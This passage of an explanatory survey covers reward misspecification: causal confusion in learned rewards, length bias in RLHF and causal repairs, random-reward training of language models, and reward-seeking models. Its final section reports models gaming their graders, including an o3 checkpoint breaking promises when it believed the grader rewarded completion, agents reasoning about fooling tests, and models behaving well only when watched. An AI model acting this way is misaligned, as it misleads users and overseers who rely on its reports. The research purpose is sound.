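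On the ramp, as with the footballer that taps the ball, an agent with a poorer causal model of its reward would serve the designers better, because it would merge like everybody else. Trained agents provide somewhat indirect evidence that causal knowledge does this kind of harm. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks, not their causal knowledge, and a larger network may simply be better at carrying out a plan. The COVID experiment is more direct, because extra testing changed only what the agent could find out about infections, but the true reward fell only slightly.

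Whether an outcome counts as worse also depends on the goal. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the patient's expected costs, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved on emergency visits. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar simulator, but their goal is health, and the fault in their proxy is that it rewards saving money on insulin. By their standard, the larger networks' treatment might well have been an improvement.

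Greater capability did no harm when the best available way to raise the proxy reward also served the goal. In *Riverraid*, a shooting game, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving and penalized it for shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, and their scores rose because the game also awards points for passing checkpoints. This worked only when agents had to fly to survive. Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the clock keeps running, and they collected the survival reward without going anywhere.

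## Rewards learned from human preferences

Designers who cannot write a good reward can ask people to compare examples of behaviour, then fit a reward function to those people's choices. Chatbot developers do this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Designers then don't have to choose a measure such as average speed by hand, but the fitted function can be just as bad a measure.

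The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring attempt B to attempt A depends on their rewards:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the total reward for everything in A. If B scores 2 points more than A, people should choose B 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model, the network that computes r, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

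A person's choice between attempts shows which one they preferred but not why. A feature that usually accompanies better attempts can explain the choices almost as well as whatever made those attempts better. The CoinRun agents had a correct reward but followed something correlated with it. When the reward is learned, the reward itself can contain the same kind of error, and an agent may then pursue that mistaken reward very competently.

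### Accurate rewards, useless robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied causal confusion in learned rewards systematically, using three simulated robots. One moves the tip of its arm to a target, one feeds a patient with a spoon, and one scratches an itch on a patient's arm. They replaced human judges with a known true reward so they could measure exactly how well the results served the goal. They produced attempts of varying quality by making a trained expert act at random some of the time, and fitted each reward model to 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

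| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the bad policy got a higher learned reward than the good one, so poor training of the policies can't explain these failures. In feeding, for example, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, which means learning a reward function that has low error on test data but leads an agent that optimizes it to do poorly on the true reward.

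The feeding robot shows how both halves of the definition can hold at once. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward rises as the distance |d| shrinks, but the learned reward rises as d decreases. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front, where d and |d| are equal, so the test comparisons rarely revealed the difference. The policy's behavior exposed it, because moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head raised the learned reward further.

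In the reaching task, the recorded attempts contained a slight correlation between joint speed and the true reward. The reward model gave speed a small positive weight, which did little harm at ordinary speeds. The policy folded the arm and spun it very fast, multiplying that small weight by speeds the comparisons never covered. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it ranked a spinning folded arm higher than both.

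### What the reward model sees

In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the joint angles and speeds. As Tien and colleagues removed such distractors step by step, the policy's true performance improved almost in proportion. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position. That position does matter, but the reward model had learned its effect incorrectly.

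Hiding relevant information from the reward model can be worse. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, a policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food, but only 4% of the time with the food hidden from the reward model. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the reward model needed this information to infer what the judge had been responding to, even though the policy could do the task without it.

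The researchers also tried several kinds of imperfect judge. One chose probabilistically, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and another skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor. The resulting reward models were at least as accurate on test data as one fitted to a perfect judge's choices, but they led to far worse policies. In the same experiments, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy did worse than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

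The scratching task remained unsolved even with more data, larger networks, perfect judgements, no distractors and all the relevant information. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model a ready-made signal showing whether the robot had just scratched properly. That signal combines contact, movement and force, which the network had apparently not learned to do itself.

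Laidlaw and colleagues had some success with penalties that kept an agent close to familiar behaviour. Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty, but it made performance worse. They attribute this to the extra network that estimated the penalty, which the agent could also exploit.

### Why length earns reward

With chatbots, the standard example of a misleading feature is the length of an answer. As in the earlier example of padded answers, quality is a confounder, here of length and rating:

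length ← quality → rating

A reward model that could measure quality perfectly would have no use for length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a model that can't. A hidden variable raises both quality and length, the model sees only a noisy measure of quality, and length ends up with a positive weight although it has no effect on preference. The reason is easiest to see with simpler numbers. Suppose that

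measured quality = quality + noise

length = quality + other influences

and that quality, the noise and the other influences are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If all three follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is

estimated quality = ⅓ × measured quality + ⅓ × length

The formula predicts quality for ordinary answers at least as well as any other. But if a language model adds a unit of length without improving anything, its score still rises by a third. The estimate is correct for P(quality | length) but not for P(quality | do(length)). Hiding the food from the robot's reward model had a similar effect, because the model put too much weight on the features still available to it.

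The real graph probably has more arrows. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) allows content and length to affect each other, and cites evidence that human raters often prefer a longer answer even when the content is the same. If so, there is also an arrow from length to rating. A reward model that learned this arrow would predict the ratings correctly but misjudge quality. Causal analysis of the ratings couldn't remove the arrow, because length really would affect them, so somebody has to decide that length should not count.

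### Three repairs

Kim and colleagues build comparisons in which length and content vary separately. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a shorter answer B. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites A at B's length, or B at A's length, while trying to keep the meaning the same. If most such rewrites reverse the ranking, the original preference depended on length. Kim and colleagues selected 49,861 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and most rewrites reversed the ranking in 23,651 of them (47%).

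The researchers then trained the reward model on the reversed pairs, with B labeled as better than the shortened A. They added pairs in which the content got worse but the length stayed about the same, for a total of 412,286 comparisons. The labels for the reversed pairs came from changes in a reward model's rankings, so no person confirmed that B was the better answer.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) presents CausalRM, which changes the network instead of the data. It splits the network's internal summary of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second network learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while training adjusts the summary to make those predictions fail. A penalty limits the information in the causal part, but the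 two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original summary, which prevents the method from discarding information.

People can also explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone training a robot to fetch a box big enough for toys. If the big box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, the choices fit "red is better" as well as "big is better". The explanation "because it picks up the large box" shows that the person chose by size.

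Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network to turn each attempt into a vector φ. It splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder

Each part contributes to the reward. Training makes the first part account for the person's choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also makes the remainder contribute equally to both attempts. Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, not language models, and generated the reasons automatically.

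All three repairs raised the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly:

| Repair and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs: chatbot answers where people preferred a much shorter one | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Counterfactual pairs: RewardBench, a general benchmark | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| CausalRM: maths, same sources as training | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| CausalRM: maths, new sources | 83.0% | 85.6% |
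| CausalRM: dialogue, same source as training | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| CausalRM: dialogue, new sources | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| ReCouPLe: pick up the larger cube, colours swapped | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| ReCouPLe: new robot task | 54.7% | 66.3% |

The counterfactual pairs produced the most striking gain but the least impressive final scores. Random guessing would score about 50% on both tests. The original model consistently chose the longer answer in the first test, so it was usually wrong. The repaired model seems to have stopped relying on length without learning much about quality.

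ReCouPLe did best where the misleading feature was easiest to see. When the reward model worked from images and trained on four tasks, its accuracy on the task of picking up the larger cube with the colours swapped was 96%, compared with 53% for the same kind of model without reasons. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe still scored 78% on the version of the test shown in the table. But on one of the four tasks, pulling the cube, both versions of ReCouPLe were slightly less accurate than the model without reasons when the input was not an image.

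### Naming the misleading feature

The counterfactual pairs address only length, and a designer has to know whether the reward model favours long or short answers. In Yang and colleagues' maths experiments, the ordinary reward models gave long solutions lower scores. Someone who assumed the usual bias towards long answers and added a penalty for length would have made the actual bias worse.

CausalRM doesn't need a list of misleading features. To test it, the researchers planted one by putting the stock phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time the phrase was equally common in both. On dialogue from the training source, accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 for CausalRM.

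It isn't obvious why this works. The phrase helps to predict people's choices in training, and the method removes anything that predicts them from the non-causal part, so the phrase should end up in the causal part along with quality. The limit on information may lead the network to drop a cue it doesn't need, but the training objective doesn't identify which cue is the cause.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that, under their assumptions, a reward model can separate the effects of several features if every combination of those features occurs in the comparisons. Separating the effects of two features takes a great deal of data when they nearly always occur together, and is impossible when they always do. The clinic data had the same problem because no young patient received treatment A.

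They tested it with two features that both matter, truthfulness and following instructions, in a reward that gave the first a weight of ¼ and the second ¾. They varied the correlation between the two in training, then tested the model on answers where the correlation was negative:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar answers | Accuracy when the correlation reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
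| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full source dataset is 0.63, so this situation is ordinary. A method that only removes irrelevant features would miss the error, because both features are relevant and the model gives them the wrong weights.

Raters' interests can also confound preference data, because they affect both the prompts and the choices. Someone who cares about medical detail, for example, will ask specialist questions and also prefer technical answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with two groups of raters. One group judged helpfulness and wrote everyday requests, while the other judged harmlessness and wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. When each group wrote only its own kind of prompt, no reward model they tried reached 55% accuracy in predicting how a group would judge the other's prompts.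 A design similar to CausalRM's helped when the data included some mixed cases. They conclude that developers should collect comparisons that vary one feature at a time.

Another approach is to name the good features instead of the bad ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a Google DeepMind method in which a language model lists qualities that should matter, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, since neither answer is useful for that question. This teaches the reward model to ignore differences that don't make an answer more useful. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%. No one has to foresee every misleading feature, but the language model has to be right about which qualities matter.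 ReCouPLe similarly depends on the person giving the reason to be right about what matters.

Researchers are also trying to find the misleading features automatically. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) extracts features from inside a reward model that scores steps of mathematical reasoning, then corrects for them with the kind of adjustment the clinic could have made for age. According to *RewardExplainer* (2026), other recent work uses language models to propose and test possible biases.

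### When an edit changes too much

A counterfactual pair is useful only if the edit changed only what it was supposed to change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that those beginning with a vowel began with a consonant, and vice versa. The first letter should have no effect on the reward, but GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. In one case the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for evidence that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

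Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the vowel but not the errors, and this review again scored −5.6. The estimated effect is therefore

score(rewritten twice) − score(rewritten once) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Both texts have been through the editor, so its incidental changes cancel out if they are the same in both directions and affect the score independently of the feature being tested. The first condition may well fail for length, because a model that shortens an answer drops details and one that lengthens it may invent some.

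With this correction, Reber and colleagues found that length affected several leading reward models much less than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They think reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it seemed, and may have begun to penalize complexity.

Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether their edits preserved meaning. It rejected well under 1% of the pairs that were supposed to keep their content, so either GPT-4o-mini was extremely good at preserving meaning or the check was lenient.

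DynaCF (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a more cautious method that uses edited answers only to find suspicious comparisons. It changes surface features of the preferred answer, such as formatting or stock phrases, and measures how far the reward model's score moves. Comparisons with large shifts then get less weight in training. On the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller of two models. When the weights were instead calculated once, before training, the results were worse than with no weights at all. A bad edit does less damage in this method because the reward model never trains on it, but it can still lead the method to discount a sound comparison.

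### After a policy has trained on the repaired reward

The robots' learned rewards were highly accurate until a policy was trained to maximize them, so higher accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is weak evidence that a repair works. Some of these studies also trained policies.

Kim and colleagues' policy did better than expected from the near-chance benchmark scores. Its win rate against another chatbot, adjusted for length, rose from 19% to 37%, and its answers were 45% shorter. ODIN, an earlier fix that separates length from quality inside the reward model, had similar benchmark scores in the same study, but the policy trained on its reward won only 12% of the time.

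CausalRM has stronger evidence, because a maths problem has a correct answer and the researchers could check the policy's work directly. On problems from the same sources as the training data:

| Reward model | Accuracy of reward model | Correct answers after policy training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
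| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM, an earlier method that also limits the information in the reward model, was less than two points behind the ordinary model in accuracy, but training on it made the policy much worse. The gap between its predicted reward and the real results grew as training continued, as it had for the robots. CausalRM avoided this, but it beat GoalRM, an earlier method with no causal split, by only 1.5 points.

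Hwang and colleagues report that ReCouPLe as much as doubled policy performance on new tasks. Their policies learned offline from recorded attempts, which was probably an easier test than letting a robot explore freely and find errors in the reward.

A repair can also achieve its aim but do harm elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model, with a penalty for each token (word fragment) in the answer. As they increased the penalty, the average answer length fell from 204 tokens to 170. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. This is probably because hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour confident answers, so removing hedges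 both reduced the penalty and raised the reward. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have concluded that the repair had worked.

This was a plain penalty, cruder than the causal methods, but a proof in the same paper applies more widely. Lamparth and colleagues hold the reward model, the repair, the true reward and the test answers fixed, and construct four starting policies for which the repair has different outcomes: it works, it works but strengthens another bias, it only swaps one bias for another, or it overcorrects and lowers the true reward. Testers therefore can't predict the outcome from any score computed on those answers, even if they know the true quality of every answer.

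Published corrections for length bias can overshoot. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested an existing correction, the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four best reward models now favoured short ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found a similar overshoot in training. The policy's answers became 35% shorter with no correction and 34% longer with the full correction. Both changes came from the policy exploiting the reward's remaining dependence on length, and neither is evidence that shorter or longer answers are more correct.

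Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs to learned rewards and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. They recommend training policies on the reward before and after the repair, then comparing the answers' true quality and at least their length, confidence and sycophancy. This test would cover only the biases that someone thought to measure. It also requires a measure of true quality, which exists for trivia and maths but not for most of the tasks that led developers to collect human preferences.

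## Language models trained on random rewards

The rewards in the earlier cases all carried some information about the designers' goal, even if it was faulty. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a reward that carried none by training language models on mathematics problems and rewarding their answers at random. One model's score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the same training rewarded correct answers.

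### Learning from answers that a program can check

In mathematics, developers can often do without a learned reward model. A program called a verifier compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A popular algorithm for learning from such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
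2. The verifier gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. An update makes every token in the answers with positive advantages more likely, and every token in the answers with negative advantages less likely.

For example, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

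GRPO also takes a limit called *clipping* from PPO. A positive advantage stops pushing a token's probability up once it is more than, say, 20% above its value when the model wrote the answers, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it is more than 20% below that value.

Random-reward training replaces the verifier with a coin toss. Four answers are as likely to receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 as 0, 1, 0 and 1, which would push the model in the opposite direction. Without clipping, these updates cancel on average. They may not cancel within a single run, which has only one sequence of tosses, so one would expect the model to drift but not to get better at mathematics.

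### Which models improved

The 21.4-point gain came from testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Shao and colleagues also tried two rewards that, unlike the random one, depend on what the model wrote. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers in the right format raised it by 13.8.

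Random rewards often failed to help models from two other families, Llama3 and OLMo2. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that the gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition test. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen or to mathematics.

Some of Qwen's improvement came from a low starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that, before reinforcement learning, the model did much worse when questions were in the official chat format, which was not used in its pre-training. Much of the apparent gain only returned the model to the score it could already reach without that format. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reported that replacing the default prompt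 with a "spurious" one was enough alone to improve performance by 19.4%.

### Three explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, and Wu and colleagues give an example of how this could work. If a token has a probability of 0.85, the 20% limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies. If the probability drops below 0.68, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases, so the net effect is to raise the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. It can cross either limit, so the upward and downward effects of clipping roughly cancel.

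Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions as code without running it, and in that model, doing so is correlated with correct answers. With spurious rewards, the share of solutions written this way rose from 65% to over 90%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same model on random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They conclude that clipping makes the model's already likely outputs more likely but doesn't supply a useful learning signal.

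Wu and colleagues instead blame contaminated test data, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pre-training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. On a test released later, it completed none of the problems when given the same share of the text. Random rewards might therefore only have made the model more likely to recite answers it had memorized.

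To check, they generated new arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. This is good evidence that the MATH-500 gains didn't reflect a general improvement in mathematics, but weaker evidence that memorization caused them. The new problems were long calculations that the model often got wrong, and this low accuracy might explain why random rewards failed.

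Chen and colleagues' own explanation depends on accuracy. A model that is usually right writes few wrong answers for a coin toss to reward. Suppose it writes 16 answers, of which n are correct. Before rescaling, correct rewards would give the correct answers a combined advantage of

n × (1 − n/16)

which is 4 if eight answers are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards reduce this combined advantage to zero on average, so an accurate model loses less. But this explains only why random rewards do accurate models little harm. Some other mechanism has to produce the gain.

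Their experiments show that accuracy matters. A strong Llama model improved on random rewards, while a smaller and weaker Qwen2.5-Math model did not improve as much, although it too had probably seen the test. Contamination is therefore not enough to produce the effect, but it could still be necessary, since the models that developers used to build the strong Llama model also showed signs of contamination.

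### Identical answers, different results

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released copies, or checkpoints, from many stages of its training. They used one checkpoint from the end of pre-training, which used mostly web text, and another from soon after the start of "mid-training", which used more task-focused material, including problems like those in the test. The test used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

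Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination:

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
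| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

This experiment produced gains without clipping, so clipping can't be necessary for them. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference between the two checkpoints, because both trained on the same answers with the same rewards. That number might help explain why the later checkpoint's answers led to larger gains. Mao and colleagues conclude that the starting model matters in a way that the quality of its answers doesn't capture.

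The evidence that the later checkpoint gained more is not strong. Only one of six planned statistical comparisons held up after correction for multiple tests, and it showed that the later checkpoint changed more, whether up or down. The scoring also complicates the comparison, because the models sometimes invented another question after answering, and the scorer could take a number from that extra text. When the researchers ignored the extra text, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%, which reverses their order. On that measure, training made the earlier checkpoint worse on average and the later one better.

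A second experiment started with a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5%. The researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. One of 32 runs reached 68.5% on real problems. When the researchers also replaced the instruction with random tokens, every recorded score was between 14.5% and 23%.

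Even though there was no problem to solve, the instruction seems to have prompted mathematical behaviour that the random updates could then strengthen or weaken. The two conditions differed slightly in which random tokens they allowed, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the instruction's effect.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, also found that the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on a narrow set of mathematics problems. When it trained on a broad collection of chatbot conversations, its score barely improved on one mathematics test and fell on another.

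### The best of 32 runs

Despite the 68.5% result, average accuracy across those 32 runs fell from 20.5% to 17.5%. Four runs gained more than ten points, while eight ended at 5% or less. Training on the real questions with random rewards was no more dependable. Three of 32 runs gained more than ten points, and 15 ended at 5% or less.

Runs differ this much because the reward neither corrects a run that gets worse nor preserves a good result. One run that trained on unrelated questions reached 86% after 300 steps but finished at 22.5%. Another was at 18.5% after 400 steps and finished at 86.5%. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues gave correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. Two of the five runs were at 78.5% and 90.5% after 100 steps but ended at 1% and 3%.

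Picking the best run also brings back information about which answers are correct. The coin tosses that set the random reward don't depend on that information, but someone has to mark the test to find out which of the 32 models did best. The average score is a better guide to what the training usually does than the best score, which shows only that a high score is possible.

### A control for the reward

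When a model improves after training on correct answers, it is natural to credit the reward. But training also exposes the model to a particular kind of prompt, changes its answer format and strengthens some of its habits. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of the reward's content. A random-reward control can, because it keeps the model, prompts and algorithm the same and changes only how the rewards are assigned. In the notation used for the clinic, the effect of the content is

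E[score | do(correct rewards)] − E[score | do(random rewards)]

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 points when trained with random rewards. The difference, 7.7 points, is about a quarter of the improvement that one might have credited to correct rewards. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends controls of this kind, along with tests on several model families.

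The answer can be very different for another model. These are Mao and colleagues' average gains when each OLMo-2 checkpoint trained on its own answers:

| Checkpoint | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of mid-training | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

At the end of pre-training, nearly all of the improvement depended on the reward's content. At the start of mid-training, four of the eight random-reward runs produced most of the average improvement, so a control with only one or two runs could easily have missed or exaggerated the effect.

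A reward for the right behaviour can still fail if the model almost never produces that behaviour. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time eventually learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% never learned. The researchers also found that rewards for partial progress could teach behaviour that a model almost never showed at first. Random rewards don't provide this guidance, so their effect depends much more on what the model can already do.

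### When only the final answer counts

Even if a control shows that the reward's content mattered, it doesn't show how the model reaches its answers. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward for sound reasoning, a memorized solution or an answer shaped to satisfy the grader. GRPO then reinforces every step of a rewarded answer equally, including any mistakes that didn't affect the result. Similarly, the CoinRun agents earned the same reward in training for running right as for seeking the coin.

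Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue on theoretical grounds that rewarding only outcomes favours shortcuts when the training problems allow them. Their argument relies on the idea that neural network training tends to produce simpler solutions. It implies that adding more problems of the same kind may not help, whereas more varied problems could. They also argue that rewarding individual reasoning steps can rule out shortcuts. This requires the step scores to be correct, and those scores often come from a learned reward model or another language model.

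## Language models that act on beliefs about their grader

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about unit tests, exams and reinforcement learning, whereas a CoinRun agent's network had no information about rewards or the people who set them. The language model can therefore learn to predict what its grader (the program, model or person whose score becomes its reward) will accept, and produce that whether or not it is what the developers wanted.

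*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A "belief" is information that the model has absorbed and acts on. In the most striking result, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke a promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Researchers had argued for years about whether training would produce such models.

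### Does reward become the aim?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a trained agent usually won't come to seek reward itself. In a policy-gradient algorithm, reward determines how training changes the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations about rubbish and bins that the network was using at the time. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward, but training has never strengthened a tendency to act to get the button pressed. A clever robot would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying up.

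Turner argues that although training selects the policies that earn the most reward, it selects equally strongly for aiming at reward and for aiming at anything that always accompanies reward. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent could earn the same reward by aiming at the coin, the end of the level, or reward itself.

In a reply to the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that reward and task rarely coincide perfectly. He argues that once a model understands the world well enough, a policy that chooses whatever leads to reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so training should come to favour the reward-seeking policy. Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, gives the example of a model trained on human ratings, which could almost always do slightly better by working out which action the rater would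 score highest. Steve Byrnes answers that a slight advantage in reward may not be enough, since other features of training can favour the policy that tries to complete the task.

Suppose the tests are wrong on 2% of programming problems. A model that always follows the problem statement can earn at most 98% of the available reward, while one that writes whatever passes the tests can earn all of it. The faulty grader thus gives a small advantage to the reward-seeker, whereas in CoinRun a few levels with a moved coin gave one to the intended policy.

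Turner's essay leaves room for this. Turner accepts that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward, because the tasks have reward in common, and reports not yet having analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Both conditions now apply to the leading models. A robot that learns about its button after years of tidying is a poor comparison for these models, because they could already describe a unit test before they were trained to pass one.

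Others dispute the general argument. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that anybody who finds reward-seeking plausible should also consider closely related motives, which could be just as likely and carry different risks. It groups them as *fitness-seeking*, or motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. Redwood's later essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, says that current models' misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly looks like fitness-seeking.

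### Why the two kinds of model look alike

One model might write code the way its users want, while another writes whatever it expects the grader to reward. If the grader rewards what users want, both write the same code and earn the same score.

More varied training, which helped in CoinRun, may not separate a model that seeks reward from one that serves the user. A reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly gets full marks in every new situation, and where the grader makes a mistake, it scores higher than the model that serves the user. Training can penalize a reward-seeker only when it is wrong about what the grader rewards. The two models behave differently when the grader's standards differ from what the developers want, or when nobody is grading. OpenAI made the same point about deployment in March 2026, saying that if a model behaves well because it believes someone is monitoring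 it, it will behave well only in situations where it believes that.

Reading a model's reasoning seems an easier way to find out. Many models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents that cheat on automated tests explicitly reason about fooling the grader. Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning too. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The late o3 checkpoint reasoned about the grader and returned 4.

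They nevertheless decided not to rely on stated reasoning. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints talked about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. The reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to the final action, and a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. For example, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), from October, reports a model whose behaviour depended on oversight. On one benchmark, however, that model showed awareness of being tested in only 0–1% of episodes, compared with 6–23% for the base model and a control.

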